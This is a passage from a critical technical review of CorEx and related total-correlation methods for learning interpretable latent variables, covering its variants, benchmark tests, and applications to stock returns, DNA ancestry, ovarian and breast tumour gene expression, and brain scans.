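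Most methods for learning trees of latent variables compare the observed variables in pairs or larger sets, so their running time grows at least with the square of the number of variables. Ver Steeg and Galstyan cite a survey in which only one of fifteen such methods could handle the largest data set, which had 10,000 variables and 100 samples. *Latent Tree Models for Hierarchical Topic Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that scales better. It still compares all pairs but does little other work per variable. It built a five-level tree over 10,000 words from 300,000 newspaper articles in about seven hours on a desktop computer, partly because it used a sample of only 10,000 articles to find the structure.

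Ver Steeg and Galstyan also argue that the number of samples CorEx needs doesn't grow with the number of variables, because a one-variable marginal is equally easy to estimate however many other variables there are. This holds for a latent whose labels are already fixed. But CorEx fits the labels to the same data, and with more variables there are more chance correlations to fit. The *Bio CorEx* documentation recommends smoothing the marginals to reduce spurious correlations when there are fewer than 200 samples or many variables.

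### Choosing the numbers of latents, values and layers

The user has to set the number of latents, but setting it too high does little harm in principle. If each variable has a better predictor among the other latents, a surplus latent's weights fall to zero. All the ratios then drop out of the formula and p(yⱼ|x) becomes p(yⱼ) for every row, so the latent no longer depends on the data and the user can discard it. In one demonstration, Ver Steeg and Galstyan fitted ten latents to data with five groups of variables and some unrelated noise variables. The groups were visible after ten rounds and exact after fifty, with five latents left over. The program also flags a variable as noise if it shares less than 5% of the possible information with its latent.

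Surplus latents can also split a real group. For six fair coins that always land the same way, one latent explains 6 − 1 = 5 bits, while two latents with three coins each explain 2 + 2 = 4 bits. The first layer therefore scores higher with a single latent, although a run can get stuck with two. With a second layer, the whole hierarchy scores 5 bits either way, because the two latents are identical and a latent above them explains the missing bit. A good total score therefore doesn't show whether the first layer has divided the variables sensibly.

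A reviewer of the 2014 paper objected to its statement that CorEx automatically finds the optimal number of latents, since finding the right number of clusters is provably impossible in some settings. Ver Steeg and Galstyan replied that they meant optimal according to their own objective, and that many clustering methods give a better score for every extra cluster, whereas theirs does not. That is an advantage, but real data rarely divide as cleanly as in the demonstration. *Anchored Correlation Explanation* suggests adding latents until each new one explains little more.

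The number of values each latent can take, k, remains a matter of judgment. Ver Steeg and Galstyan raised it from two to three for the stock returns of 2015. The tumour study *Comprehensive discovery of subsample gene expression components by information explanation* also used three, and set the number of first-layer latents to 200. Chen and colleagues' method determines more of the structure from the data. It adds variables to a group one at a time, and starts a new group when two latents fit the variables better than one by more than a threshold, after a penalty for the extra parameters. The user still sets this threshold and the maximum group size, and all the latents have two values.

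The user picks a shrinking series of layer sizes, such as 20, 3 and 1, and stops adding layers when a new one would explain almost nothing. Each layer passes only the most likely labels to the next, which discards the uncertainty about them. For the three noisy coins, this means using the majority vote, which loses 0.04 bits. Ver Steeg and Galstyan consider the loss small because most of the latents they learned were nearly deterministic. Near-determinism is more plausible for a latent with dozens of variables than for one with three. The procedure also never returns to a lower layer, so a bad grouping in the first layer affects every layer above it. Chen and colleagues build their layers in the same way but then refit all the probabilities in the tree together, which can correct the probabilities but not the grouping.

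### Tests on artificial data

To test whether CorEx recovers known structure, Ver Steeg and Galstyan generated data from a tree. The tree has a hidden coin at the top and eight hidden branch variables below it, each of which differs from the coin a third of the time. Each branch has c visible variables, its leaves. A leaf shows its branch's value with probability 2/c and otherwise shows a third symbol that means "erased" (an erasure channel). On average, only two leaves per branch show the branch's value, however large c is. CorEx has to sort the leaves into their eight branches.

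The test used trees with 16 to 2,048 leaves and twice as many samples as leaves, with a minimum of 200. It becomes much harder as the tree grows. With 2,048 leaves, each branch has 256, and a given leaf's value is visible in about 32 of the 4,096 samples. Two given leaves of the same branch are both visible in only 0.25 samples on average, so most pairs never appear together, and a method that compares leaves in pairs has almost no data to use. CorEx compares each leaf with a latent that pools evidence from all the leaves, and the latent has a value in most of the samples where the leaf does.

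Ver Steeg and Galstyan measured success by the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of leaves are correctly grouped together or apart according to the true tree, corrected for chance. The score is about 0 for random grouping and 1 for perfect grouping. They compared the method with k-means, hierarchical clustering, two kinds of spectral clustering, principal component analysis, ICA, non-negative matrix factorisation, a restricted Boltzmann machine (a simple neural network), and two methods for finding curved surfaces in data, Isomap and locally linear embedding.

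Nearly all of these methods did fairly well with a small or medium number of leaves. As the number grew, only CorEx kept recovering the branches, and ICA and hierarchical clustering were the next best. Ver Steeg and Galstyan also report that CorEx perfectly recovered the hidden values of the branches, and infer that it reached the global optimum. But no method could reliably recover a branch's value in every sample, because in a large tree all of the branch's leaves are erased in about 13% of samples, leaving only weak hints of its value from the other branches.

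The comparison favours CorEx in other ways. The data come from a tree in which each leaf has one parent, which is the structure the 2014 version looks for. Several rival methods ran on default settings, and erasures were coded as 0.5, halfway between the two actual values, for those that need numerical input. The reviewer who questioned the number of latents also thought k-means would have done better with a distance suited to statistical dependence. The comparison left out the most natural competitors, other methods for learning latent trees, on the grounds that they scale too poorly. The test still shows that CorEx can find groups from evidence spread thinly over many variables, where several standard methods fail.

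In their 2015 paper, Ver Steeg and Galstyan also tested data that don't form a tree. They repeated their test of the lower bound, with its four hidden coins and 400 variables, but replaced the fourth coin with the sum of the first two, so that the last hundred variables depended on two coins. They changed the rule for the weights so that a variable could belong to several latents. The new rule weights a variable's link to a latent in proportion to how often the variable predicts that latent correctly after failing to predict the latents it matches better. They call the rule a heuristic, and had not determined how closely it follows the quantity that the theory requires. With 100 samples, the program correctly connected the last hundred variables to the first two latents and not to the third, and it gave the same result on larger versions. The test shows that the rule can detect overlap, but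 the data had little noise, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases.

### The stock market example

In the same paper, Ver Steeg and Galstyan applied the overlapping version to the monthly returns of the 388 companies that stayed in the S&P 500 share index from 1998 to 2013. They used layers of 20, 3 and 1 latents and treated each month as an independent sample, which they admit is naive. Many of the groups matched industry sectors, while a restricted Boltzmann machine with the same layers showed no useful structure. Target, a retailer, had the largest overlap, with strong links to both department stores such as Macy's and home-improvement chains such as Lowe's. When they scored each month by how well it fitted the learned dependence, the 2008 crash was the most unusual event. The groupings are plausible, but Ver Steeg and Galstyan judged them by eye and did not score them against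 the official sectors. According to the *Bio CorEx* documentation, a user also found that the results could no longer be reproduced after the developers added one line to prevent numerical errors on gene data. The line keeps an estimate of each variable's spread from falling below 0.25, and removing it restores the original behaviour.

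## Overlapping, linear and neural versions

The 2014 version of CorEx works only with discrete variables and assigns each variable to a single latent. Later versions remove these and several other limits, but each involves a tradeoff.

### Overlap, continuous data and small samples

The most flexible version is Bio CorEx, which Ver Steeg and Shirley Pepke adapted for biological data. According to Ver Steeg, it accepts both continuous and discrete variables, lets latents overlap and handles missing entries. These features require only small changes to the updates. For a continuous variable, the program records a mean and a spread under each label instead of a table of frequencies. When an entry is missing, the program omits that variable's ratio from the product, so a person who skipped ten of fifty questions still gets a label based on the other forty. Overlap comes from the 2015 rule for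 the weights.

The program also smooths its estimates, because small samples make unrelated variables look related. Suppose we have 100 samples and a two-valued latent that is unrelated to the data. Its estimated mutual information with each two-valued variable will still average about 0.007 bits by chance. Over 20,000 variables these errors add up to about 144 bits, while the term that CorEx subtracts cannot exceed 1 bit. A meaningless latent would therefore appear to explain more than 140 bits of dependence. Bayesian smoothing counteracts this by pulling the estimated marginals towards independence when the evidence is weak.

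This makes the program slower and probably less sensitive to weak but real dependence, though Ver Steeg describes it as quick for up to thousands of variables. Its main test was on gene activity in tumours. A related program for text handles hundreds of thousands of variables by taking advantage of most words being absent from most documents. It also lets users anchor topics to chosen words.

### One latent at a time

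All these programs need the user to choose the number of latents in advance. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2015), in *The Information Sieve*, avoid this by extracting one latent at a time. They fit a single two-valued latent Y, round it to its most likely label, and then replace each variable Xᵢ with a remainder that holds whatever Y did not capture. The remainder must carry no information about Y, and anyone who has both the remainder and Y must be able to recover Xᵢ exactly. If X̄ stands for all the remainders together with Y, then

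TC(X) = TC(X̄) + TC(X;Y)

This is an equation, whereas the original hierarchy had only a bound. The procedure then treats X̄ as the data and fits another latent, repeating until a new one explains nothing. Since Y is part of X̄, later latents can build on earlier ones. Fitting one latent at a time removes the need for weights that divide up the variables. Every weight in the update formula is 1, so the proof that updates never lower the objective covers the whole fit of each latent. The result may still be only a local optimum.

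In the example of the three noisy coins, the sieve's latent is the majority vote, and each coin's remainder records whether that coin disagreed with the vote. The remainders carry no information about which side won, and the coins can be recovered from the remainders and the vote together. The remainders are still slightly dependent, because at most one coin can disagree, and this accounts for the 0.04 bits that the vote left unexplained. A second latent that copies one of the remainders would explain about 0.03 of those bits. It would improve the score but describe only a side effect of the voting rule, so an extra latent that raises the score need not correspond to anything in the world.

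Ver Steeg and Galstyan tried the sieve on 50,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, each an image of 784 black or white pixels. The sieve extracted twelve latents, which explained about 40 bits of total correlation. The researchers could roughly redraw a digit from its twelve latent values. They could also estimate those values from the top half of an image and use them to fill in the bottom half.

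In a separate test of compression, they used a single latent with many values. To store a digit, they recorded the latent's value and then the pixels that differed from the most likely image for that value. They shuffled the pixels in the same way in every image so that no method could exploit the similarity between neighbouring pixels.

| Coding method | Bits per digit |
|---|---|
| gzip, a standard compression program | 328 |
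| Each pixel coded separately | 297 |
| Closest of 100 random digits, plus corrections | 267 |
| Latent with 20 values, plus corrections | 266 |
| Latent with 100 values, plus corrections | 243 |

The latent with 100 values saves 54 bits compared with coding the pixels separately, so the total correlation of the digits is at least about 54 bits. The twelve-latent sieve therefore left much of it unexplained.

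Remainders become hard to estimate reliably because the number of values they need can grow with each layer. A two-valued variable may need a three-valued remainder, which in turn needs a four-valued one. Ver Steeg and Galstyan allowed one extra value per layer and accepted that some remainders still carried information about Y. They subtracted this information from their bound. Ver Steeg later judged the discrete sieve impractical for most real problems.

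With continuous data, the remainder is easy to compute. In the linear sieve of Ver Steeg and colleagues, the latent is a weighted sum of the variables, and the remainder is each variable minus its best linear prediction given the latent. If r is the correlation between a standardised variable and the latent, the update makes the variable's weight proportional to r/(1 − r²). A variable with a correlation of 0.9 gets about seven times the weight of one with a correlation of 0.5, so the latent soon depends mostly on the variables it correlates with most strongly. The sieve can separate some mixtures of Gaussian (bell-curve) signals, which ICA cannot do. Ver Steeg and colleagues usually ran the fit ten times and kept the best result. The linear sieve is fast and works well for the first few latents, but small numerical errors build up as one extracts more.

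### Linear CorEx

Linear CorEx fits all its latents together instead of one by one. Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues, in *Fast structure learning with modular regularization* (2019), designed it for data with far more variables than samples. Each latent is again a weighted sum of the variables plus some noise, and the objective adds a new term to the one-layer version:

minimise TC(X|Y) + TC(Y) + Σ Qᵢ

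The terms Qᵢ encourage a modular structure, in which each variable has one parent latent. They are based on a theorem that a model with Gaussian variables is modular exactly when TC(X|Y) and TC(Y) are zero and the latents remain independent given any single variable. This last condition fails if a variable has two parents. Two dice, for example, are independent, but if you know that they add up to 7, you can work out either one from the other.

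Each Qᵢ compares two predictions of Xᵢ from the latents. One is the best possible prediction, μᵢ, and the other, νᵢ, is the prediction that would be best if the model were modular:

Qᵢ = ½ log [average of (Xᵢ − νᵢ)² / average of (Xᵢ − μᵢ)²]

The ratio is 1 and Qᵢ is zero when the model is modular. Otherwise νᵢ is a worse prediction than μᵢ, and Qᵢ is positive. The choice also saves computation. Finding μᵢ requires inverting a matrix, but μᵢ also appears in TC(X|Y), and the two terms containing it cancel. The remaining expression depends only on νᵢ, which one can compute from the correlations between single variables and single latents. As in the original CorEx, the computation for each step grows in proportion to the number of variables. For the graphical lasso, a standard method that looks for sparse direct links between variables, it grows at least as fast as the cube of that number.

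The program uses ordinary gradient descent. Ver Steeg and colleagues were surprised to find that it handled weak correlations better than very strong ones, perhaps because nearly noiseless data create many sharp local optima. They therefore add artificial noise to the data at first and remove it over seven rounds.

The 2019 experiments include a hard test of grouping. Each of 64 hidden factors influences an equal share of the variables, but the noise in each variable has ten times the variance of the signal. Two variables with the same parent have a correlation of only about 0.09, and chance typically produces correlations of about 0.06 with the test's 300 samples, so the correlation between two variables is poor evidence that they share a parent. However, the average of 100 variables with the same parent has a correlation of about 0.95 with that parent. A method that pools variables should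 therefore do better as each group grows, and linear CorEx was the only method tested that approached a perfect grouping. A theoretical bound shows that no method could reliably succeed here with fewer than 576 variables. The improvement persisted when Ver Steeg and colleagues made the factors dependent or gave variables extra parents.

They also tested how well linear CorEx estimates covariances, which measure how pairs of variables vary together, on 51 public data sets with fewer samples than variables. Linear CorEx assigned the highest probability to new data on 32 of them, and Ledoit–Wolf, a much simpler method that shrinks the estimated covariances towards zero, did so on 18 others. The graphical lasso may have done worse than it should have because the test used a fast version that was practical only with strong sparsity settings. On the weekly returns of 1,491 American companies, linear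 CorEx predicted the covariances of the next 26 weeks better than every rival. Among its first ten latents, one was most strongly related to homebuilders, one to electric utilities, and two to different kinds of bank. Ver Steeg and colleagues named each latent based on its top three companies and did not test whether the names predicted which other companies belonged.

Linear CorEx is fast enough for brain scans with 148,262 measured points, although training on them was unstable until the researchers smoothed the images. Its latents are linear, so it can miss nonlinear dependence, such as that between a number and its square. It is not guaranteed to find the best solution, and its modular bias will not suit every domain. *Efficient Covariance Estimation from Temporal Data* (2019) stresses that this bias is only a preference. A fitted model may therefore still have variables with several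 parents.

### Latent tree models

Latent tree models are an older family with stronger guarantees. They assume that a tree of latents connects the observed variables, and some methods provably recover that tree given enough data. In a Gaussian tree, correlations multiply along the path from one variable to another. Suppose two variables have the same parent and correlate with it at 0.8 and 0.6. Then the first variable's correlation with any third variable elsewhere in the tree is 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 times the second's. A method can find siblings by looking for pairs with such a constant ratio, insert their parent, and repeat one level up.

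Exact correlations would reveal the exact tree, but real methods have to estimate the correlations from samples, and the methods' guarantees require the number of samples to grow at least logarithmically with the number of variables. In an earlier draft of the linear CorEx work, Ver Steeg and Galstyan included a latent tree method in the grouping test. It was clearly the best method when there were few variables, but it lost its lead as the number of variables grew and the number of samples stayed fixed. It was also the slowest, and exceeded a two-hour limit on the largest examples. Chen and colleagues' topic trees show that some tree methods scale further.

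The guarantee matters to anyone who needs stable latents, because two successful runs must agree if the data come from a tree and the sample is large enough. No version of CorEx guarantees this, even when the data meet its assumptions. But few real data sets form an exact tree, and the theorem does not establish which tree a method should find when none is correct.

### Neural CorEx and the variational autoencoder

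Neural networks can compute latents other than discrete labels and weighted sums. *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation* (Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2018) keeps the one-layer CorEx objective, Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y) − Σⱼ I(Yⱼ;X), and uses an encoder network to map each data point x to a probability distribution over the latents, p(y|x).

They cannot compute the objective directly, because that would require the true probability of each variable given the latents. A second network, the decoder, supplies a guess, q(xᵢ|y). A wrong guess can only lower the estimate of I(Xᵢ;Y), so the estimate is a lower bound. The information that each latent carries about the data needs an upper bound instead. To get one, Gao and colleagues replace the latents' true distribution with a fixed one, r(y), usually a standard Gaussian. Putting the two together gives

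TC_L(X;Y) ≥ Σ H(Xᵢ) + average of log q(x|y) − KL(p(y|x) ‖ r(y))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the data. For the majority vote of the three noisy coins, the separate entropies add up to 3 bits. The best decoder guesses each coin with 91% confidence, which makes the middle term −1.31 bits. If r is a fair coin, the last term subtracts 1 bit. The total is 0.69 bits, exactly the dependence that the vote explains.

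The first term depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The other two are the training objective of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that learns to compress data into a random latent code and reconstruct the data from it. An ordinary VAE therefore maximises a lower bound on the CorEx objective, provided that its decoder treats the variables as independent given the code. This condition forces the code to carry all the dependence that the model captures, whereas a more powerful decoder could model the dependence between neighbouring pixels itself and ignore the code.

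The equivalence also extends to several layers. Gao and colleagues sum the objectives of all the layers, which gives the objective of a hierarchical VAE, and train the layers together. Unlike the original layer-by-layer fit, joint training can revise a bad grouping at the bottom. If a layer contributes a positive amount to the total, its latents must have a lower total correlation than those in the layer below.

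The published test of this hierarchy was small, using the handwritten digits with a layer of 64 continuous latents and a single ten-valued latent above it. The top latent sorted the images by digit with 85% accuracy, although training used no labels. Of the 64 lower latents, the two with the most information about the images appeared to control the digit's rotation and width.

For photographs of faces, Gao and colleagues used one layer of 2,048 latents and halved the penalty on five of them so they would carry more information. Changing these five one at a time seemed to alter skin colour, head direction, smile, amount of hair and lighting. In a standard VAE, the two most informative latents each mixed two such features. The pictures are suggestive, but Gao and colleagues named the features by looking at them, and they point out that the skin-colour and lighting latents have similar visible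 effects.

Networks are also somewhat less transparent. In the original CorEx, anyone can list how much each variable contributes to a latent and recompute the label by hand. A neural latent depends on the variables through several layers of weights, so a reader has to infer its meaning from examples.

### Penalising dependence among the latents

Much of the work on disentangled representations uses total correlation for a different purpose. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, two VAE variants from 2018, put extra weight on TC(Y), the dependence among the latents, because separate factors of variation, such as a face's expression and its lighting, should ideally get separate latents. Gao and colleagues show that putting extra weight on TC(Y) in the CorEx objective leads to the FactorVAE objective. The better-known β-VAE instead increases the weight on the whole KL term, which also limits how much information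 the latents can carry about the data and so makes reconstructions worse.

Latents can be independent without explaining anything, since two random numbers unrelated to the data have a total correlation of zero. The penalty is useful only alongside a term that makes the latents informative, and even then it can favour the wrong ones. In the earlier example of six visible coins, three copy a hidden coin A and three copy a hidden coin B, and A and B match 90% of the time. The latents A and B explain all 4.53 bits of dependence but have a total correlation of 0.53 bits. If B is replaced with D, which records whether B differs from A, the latents still explain all the dependence and are independent. A one-layer objective therefore gives A and D a score of 4.53 and gives A and B only 4, and extra weight on TC(Y) widens the gap.

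Yet B is easier to interpret than D, because D is a correction to A and means little without it, much like the latent that turns a product into a toy in Ruthenis's catalogue. Many human concepts are correlated as A and B are. A patient's health and the patient's chart usually agree, and someone inspecting the model would want a latent for each, rather than one for health and another for errors in the chart.

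The single-parent rule of the 2014 version avoids this problem, because a visible copy of B would need both A and D as parents. The condition behind linear CorEx's modular term also disfavors D, because once you know the value of a copy of B, A and D determine each other, while A and B are independent. A second layer helps less. It explains the dependence between A and B, but this raises their total only to 4.53, which is a tie. The neural version has neither the single-parent rule nor the modular term.

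Recent work on nonlinear ICA minimises the dependence among latents directly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a nine-layer network to separate mixed signals in *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional*. They estimate total correlation from a table of similarities between samples, without a decoder or a variational bound. *Functional Connectome of the Human Brain with Total Correlation* (2022) contrasts direct estimates of this kind with CorEx, which gives only a bound but supplies latents that help interpret the dependence.

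In 90 simulated trials with three image patterns in heavy noise, Li and colleagues recovered patterns that had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true ones, compared with 0.84 for the best of eleven linear methods. They acknowledge that without further constraints, many sets of independent latents can fit the same nonlinear data. The good result in simulation thus depends partly on the network's design and the signals they chose.

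### Current uses in deep learning

Some recent methods try to increase total correlation. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* does this for the behaviour of simulated robots. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The paper's agent also earns a bonus for high total correlation among all its latent states and actions over time, which favours regular, predictable movement such as a steady gait. One learned model predicts the next latent state from the history of states and actions, and another predicts the next action. The bonus is higher when these predictions are close to what the agent's own networks produce from the current state.

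The method beat the same learning algorithm without the bonus on five of eight control tasks. With the bonus, a one-legged robot learning to stand scored 933 instead of 683, and a walking four-legged robot scored 944 instead of 738. The agents also coped better with noise in their observations and actions, and recordings of their movements compressed into smaller files.

These results don't show that the latents describe the world well. The method maximises a lower bound that is never positive, so the bound doesn't indicate how much total correlation there is. It even reaches its maximum of zero if the latent states are random noise unrelated to the robot's situation and the actions don't depend on that situation either. Only the task reward rules this out. The agent's behaviour does become more predictable, which may be valuable for safety, but predictable behaviour can come from concepts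 that people can't read.

Contrastive learning uses total correlation to connect different kinds of data. The model learns which image, sound and text in a batch belong together. Older methods match only pairs, such as an image with its caption. *The More, the Merrier* (Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues, 2025) also combines two kinds of data and matches the combination with the third. The two kinds of match together give a lower bound on total correlation. Matching the combination helps when no pair is informative, as with the coin that lands heads exactly when two others differ. In a test of this pattern, a model trained only on pairs stayed at chance, about 3%, while the new method and Symile, an earlier method based on total correlation, solved the task.

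The advantage was smaller on digits presented as degraded images and noisy sound. Using both inputs, the new method classified 71.2% correctly, against 70.9% for Symile. Unlike Symile, it can also classify from one kind of input alone. From images it reached 64.6%, compared with 63.0% for a model trained on image–text pairs. From sound it did slightly worse than the equivalent pairwise model.

This approach extracts shared information but does not explain it in the CorEx sense. It outputs a long list of numbers for each input, without requiring that the inputs become independent given those numbers or that any single number be interpretable. The batch size also limits how much dependence it can measure. Picking the right match out of 1,024 candidates can demonstrate at most 10 bits of mutual information. The bound on total correlation adds two such terms, one for a pair and one for a combination,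 so it cannot exceed 20 bits however strongly the inputs depend on one another.

### What a world model would still need

All the versions of CorEx described here find latents in a table of samples, and the order of the rows doesn't matter. Shuffling the months in the stock data would leave the latents unchanged. A world model also needs dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next. *Efficient Covariance Estimation from Temporal Data* extends linear CorEx to changing data, but it estimates covariances rather than predicting the next state. One could put today's and tomorrow's variables in the same row, and a latent might then capture what persists from one day to the next. Another model would still have to supply the rule for how that latent changes.

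Lyo and colleagues report that a good representation can make dynamics simpler. They trained a network on still images, using InfoMax with a limit on overall activity, and found that natural videos traced straighter paths through its latents, so linear predictions of what comes next worked better. This is encouraging for learning the variables first and the dynamics later. But they did not use the CorEx objective, and predicting a video does not require knowing what would happen if someone intervened.

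Actions raise that further problem. Suppose a thermostat turns on a heater whenever a room gets cold. In the records, the heater tends to be running when the room is cold, so a latent that explains this dependence would group the two together. But planning requires knowing that turning on the heater warms the room. Adding a column for actions doesn't solve this, because the column reflects whatever rule chose the actions in the past. In the robot study, the agent learns from its own trials how latent states follow from actions, but the study doesn't try to arrange those states in a hierarchy that people could read.

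The largest tests have many variables but few latents and layers. Linear CorEx used 100 latents in a single layer for 148,262-point brain scans, and the neural hierarchy used 65 latents in two layers for 784-pixel images. A model of even one hospital would need latents for patients, staff, equipment and records, with relations that change as patients come and go. CorEx assumes a fixed list of variables, so it has no direct way to represent a new patient as another instance of a type already in the model.

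## Results in genetics, tumours and brain imaging

Biologists often have thousands of measurements on only a few hundred people. When CorEx finds a latent in such data, they can check whether it matches a label they already had, such as a person's sex, whether the genes that depend on it share a function listed in a database, and whether it helps predict something about people whose data were not used in the fit. None of the studies below includes the most demanding check, which would be an experiment that changes the supposed cause to see whether the latent changes too.

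### Ancestry and sex in human DNA

Ver Steeg and Galstyan applied the 2014 version of CorEx to DNA from 952 people in the Human Genome Diversity Project, which covers populations from around the world. The data cover 4,170 places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. CorEx received only these variants. They then used the adjusted Rand index to compare the groups of people each latent picked out with the demographic records.

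One first-layer latent identified the people from Oceania perfectly. Others almost perfectly identified Native Americans, sub-Saharan Africans and each person's sex. In the second layer, three latents closely matched broader regions: sub-Saharan Africa, Eurasia, and an "East" that combined China, Japan, Oceania and the Americas.

With 952 people, matches this close can't be due to chance, even though Ver Steeg and Galstyan looked for the best label for each latent after the fit. But ancestry and sex are strong signals in genetic data. Ancestry shifts the frequencies of many variants at once, and sex affects variants on the X chromosome because men have only one copy. The latents that matched no label could reflect something that nobody recorded, or nothing of interest.

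### Gene groups in ovarian tumours

Researchers measure a gene's activity, or expression, by counting the RNA copies that cells make of it. The expression of genes that work together often rises and falls together across tumours, so groups of dependent genes may reveal shared functions. In *Comprehensive discovery of subsample gene expression components by information explanation*, Pepke and Ver Steeg (2017) used Bio CorEx to look for such groups in 420 ovarian tumours. They took the 3,000 genes with the most variable expression and added 2,371 that had mutated in more than one tumour. The hierarchy had layers of 200, 30 and 8 latents, and each latent had three values, roughly low, medium and high expression. More than 200 first-layer latents would have explained more total correlation but taken too long to compute.

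To check for chance patterns, Pepke and Ver Steeg scrambled the expression table and fitted the model again. The latents from the real data explained much more dependence than those from the scrambled data, so most of the groups reflect real dependence. The researchers used annotation enrichment to assess separately whether the groups are biologically meaningful.

The Gene Ontology database lists the functions and processes of genes, KEGG lists pathways, and STRING lists interactions between proteins. A group of genes is enriched for an annotation if more of its members have it than expected in a random group of the same size. Pepke and Ver Steeg drew random groups to estimate the false discovery rate, the share of positive results that chance would produce. It was 1% for Gene Ontology, 5% for KEGG and 10% for protein interactions.

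Most of the 200 groups passed, typically on all three databases. Pepke and Ver Steeg counted well over a hundred interpretable groups, several times as many as k-means, hierarchical clustering or principal component analysis (PCA) produced with 200 clusters each. Ver Steeg later described the advantage as four times more enrichment.

Group size may account for part of this gap. K-means and hierarchical clustering put each gene in a single cluster, so their 200 clusters contained about 27 genes on average. CorEx groups can overlap and were larger. Pepke and Ver Steeg built PCA groups of comparable size, which averaged 78 genes. Enrichment is easier to detect in larger groups. If 5% of all genes have some annotation, a random group of 27 genes will include four or more of them about once in 23 draws. A random group of 78 will include twelve or more, which is about the same proportion, only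 once in 2,000 draws. PCA is therefore the fairest of the three comparisons. The databases are also not fully independent of the data, since STRING counts shared expression as one kind of evidence for an interaction.

Even if a method outperformed others on enrichment in a fair comparison, that would not show that a latent is legible, because enrichment describes the genes in a group and does not test predictions about tumours.

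Some individual groups are still impressive. In group 106, the leading genes were only weakly correlated in pairs, but tumours with the same latent value clustered together across the whole set. A method that compares genes in pairs would probably have missed this group, which was enriched for Wnt signalling, a pathway involved in cancer.

Some of the connections in the upper layers were also sensible. A large immune cluster included one group of genes related to immune cell activation and another related to inflammation and cell death, although the two groups shared no genes. A second-layer latent joined four groups of ribosomal proteins, which help cells build other proteins, to a group of RNAs that regulate related processes. Pepke and Ver Steeg say this detected a causal relationship, but they knew which group influences the other from earlier research, not from CorEx.

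They also tested whether higher layers are more general, by scoring how specific each Gene Ontology term is. Among all the enriched terms, general ones were relatively more common in the lowest layer, the opposite of what one would hope. The expected pattern appeared only among terms shared by a group and its parent, where general terms were more strongly enriched in the parent. This is weak evidence for a hierarchy of meaning, because a parent pools the genes of several groups and a larger pool favours broad terms anyway.

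### Groups that reflect chromosomal position

Before analysing survival, Pepke and Ver Steeg kept only groups that had fewer than 100 genes and clear Gene Ontology enrichment. They also excluded 14 groups that they presumed to reflect the genes' location on the chromosomes rather than interaction between the genes. This left 66 groups.

Genes can have dependent expression because they are close together on a chromosome. Tumours often gain or lose whole stretches of chromosome, and a tumour with an extra copy of a stretch tends to make more RNA from all the genes on it, whatever their function. Thirty unrelated genes that rise and fall together add as much total correlation as thirty equally dependent genes from one pathway, so the CorEx objective cannot distinguish the two cases. Neighbouring genes can also depend on one another in healthy tissue. *Focus on single-gene effects limits discovery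 and interpretation of complex-trait-associated variants* identifies clusters of neighbouring genes with shared expression across 13 normal human tissues.

A latent of this kind may track a real cause, the number of copies of a stretch of DNA, and a person could state that meaning correctly, but it would be a mistake to read it as a biological function. Enrichment doesn't reliably prevent this mistake, because genes with related functions sometimes sit side by side. If the fourteen groups had already passed the other two filters, as the description suggests, more than one in six of the small, well-annotated groups reflected gene position.

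Pepke and Ver Steeg could spot these groups because biologists have mapped where every gene lies. They did not confirm the explanation with copy-number data, although they mention that this could be done. Someone interpreting an AI system's latents would usually have no equivalent map of the incidental reasons why variables vary together.

### Predicting survival

Survival times were available for 376 of the ovarian cancer patients. For each of the 66 latents, Pepke and Ver Steeg fitted a standard survival model, sorted the patients by predicted risk, and compared the top 30% with the bottom 30%. They repeated the procedure with shuffled data to estimate false discovery rates.

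The results for single latents were weak, as the paper acknowledges. The best one, related to immune signalling, had a false discovery rate of nearly 0.3, meaning that about three in ten results that strong would be due to chance. Pairs of latents did better relative to shuffled pairs, and 16 of the 21 pairs tested had rates below about 0.35. A rate of 0.35 is still high, and the pairs are not independent evidence because they reuse the same few latents. PCA produced about as many components that could separate patients by survival as CorEx did, so CorEx's advantage in annotation did not carry over to this prediction task.

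The paper also makes the much bolder claim that 66 three-valued latents allow for 3⁶⁶ patient profiles and therefore "truly personalized treatment". But a sample of 420 tumours can contain at most 420 of those profiles, and the survival results support only a few of the distinctions between them.

The most interesting test applied an ovarian cancer latent, G159, to breast cancer. G159 seemed to separate ovarian patients by survival only in the long run, which suggested that it might reflect something other than their response to the initial chemotherapy. Pepke and Ver Steeg computed its values for breast tumours from a collection of 780, without refitting the latent, and found that patients with different values also differed in survival. This is evidence that the latent transfers to new data, but the researchers fitted the survival model to the breast cancer patients, so they did not predict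 in advance who would live longer.

Genes in the G159 group belong to a network that other researchers had already studied in laboratory models of breast cancer. In those experiments, a small RNA molecule acted on the gene TET3, which in turn influenced how tumours spread. This is the closest any of this work comes to experimental confirmation, but the experiments tested only a few of the genes in breast cancer and did not test whether changing them changes the latent or affects ovarian tumours.

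### Independent work on breast tumours

Ver Steeg is an author of both studies described so far, so work by outsiders deserves particular attention. But not every tumour study that mentions CorEx uses this method. In *Transcriptional immune suppression and up-regulation of double-stranded DNA damage and repair repertoires* (Lin, Jo and colleagues, 2024), "CorEx" is short for "core + co-expressed" and refers to 643 genes that help identify tumours with circles of DNA outside the chromosomes.

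The largest independent application to tumours is by Dawood, Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-linking breast tumor transcriptomic states and tissue histology*. They fitted 200 binary latents to the expression of 5,676 genes in 1,082 breast cancer patients. They applied the model to two other patient collections and found consistent relations between each latent and the genes in its group. They also checked that the latents did not simply reveal which hospital or laboratory a sample came from.

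Several latents matched facts that doctors already record. One of them, G25, had a rank correlation of 0.68 with whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors and 0.58 with whether it has progesterone receptors. Its correlation with mutations in the cancer gene TP53 was −0.59. It also separated two known subtypes of breast cancer and was associated with tumours whose cells still form tubes.

G25 clearly tracks something real, but it is harder to say what, because "hormone receptors present", "TP53 intact" and the name of a subtype all fit it moderately well, and these properties tend to occur together. Some details also conflict. Across patients, G25 went with less cell division and less inflammation, but among the image patches that Dawood and colleagues selected as most typical of each value, those for G25 = 1 had more dividing and inflammatory cells.

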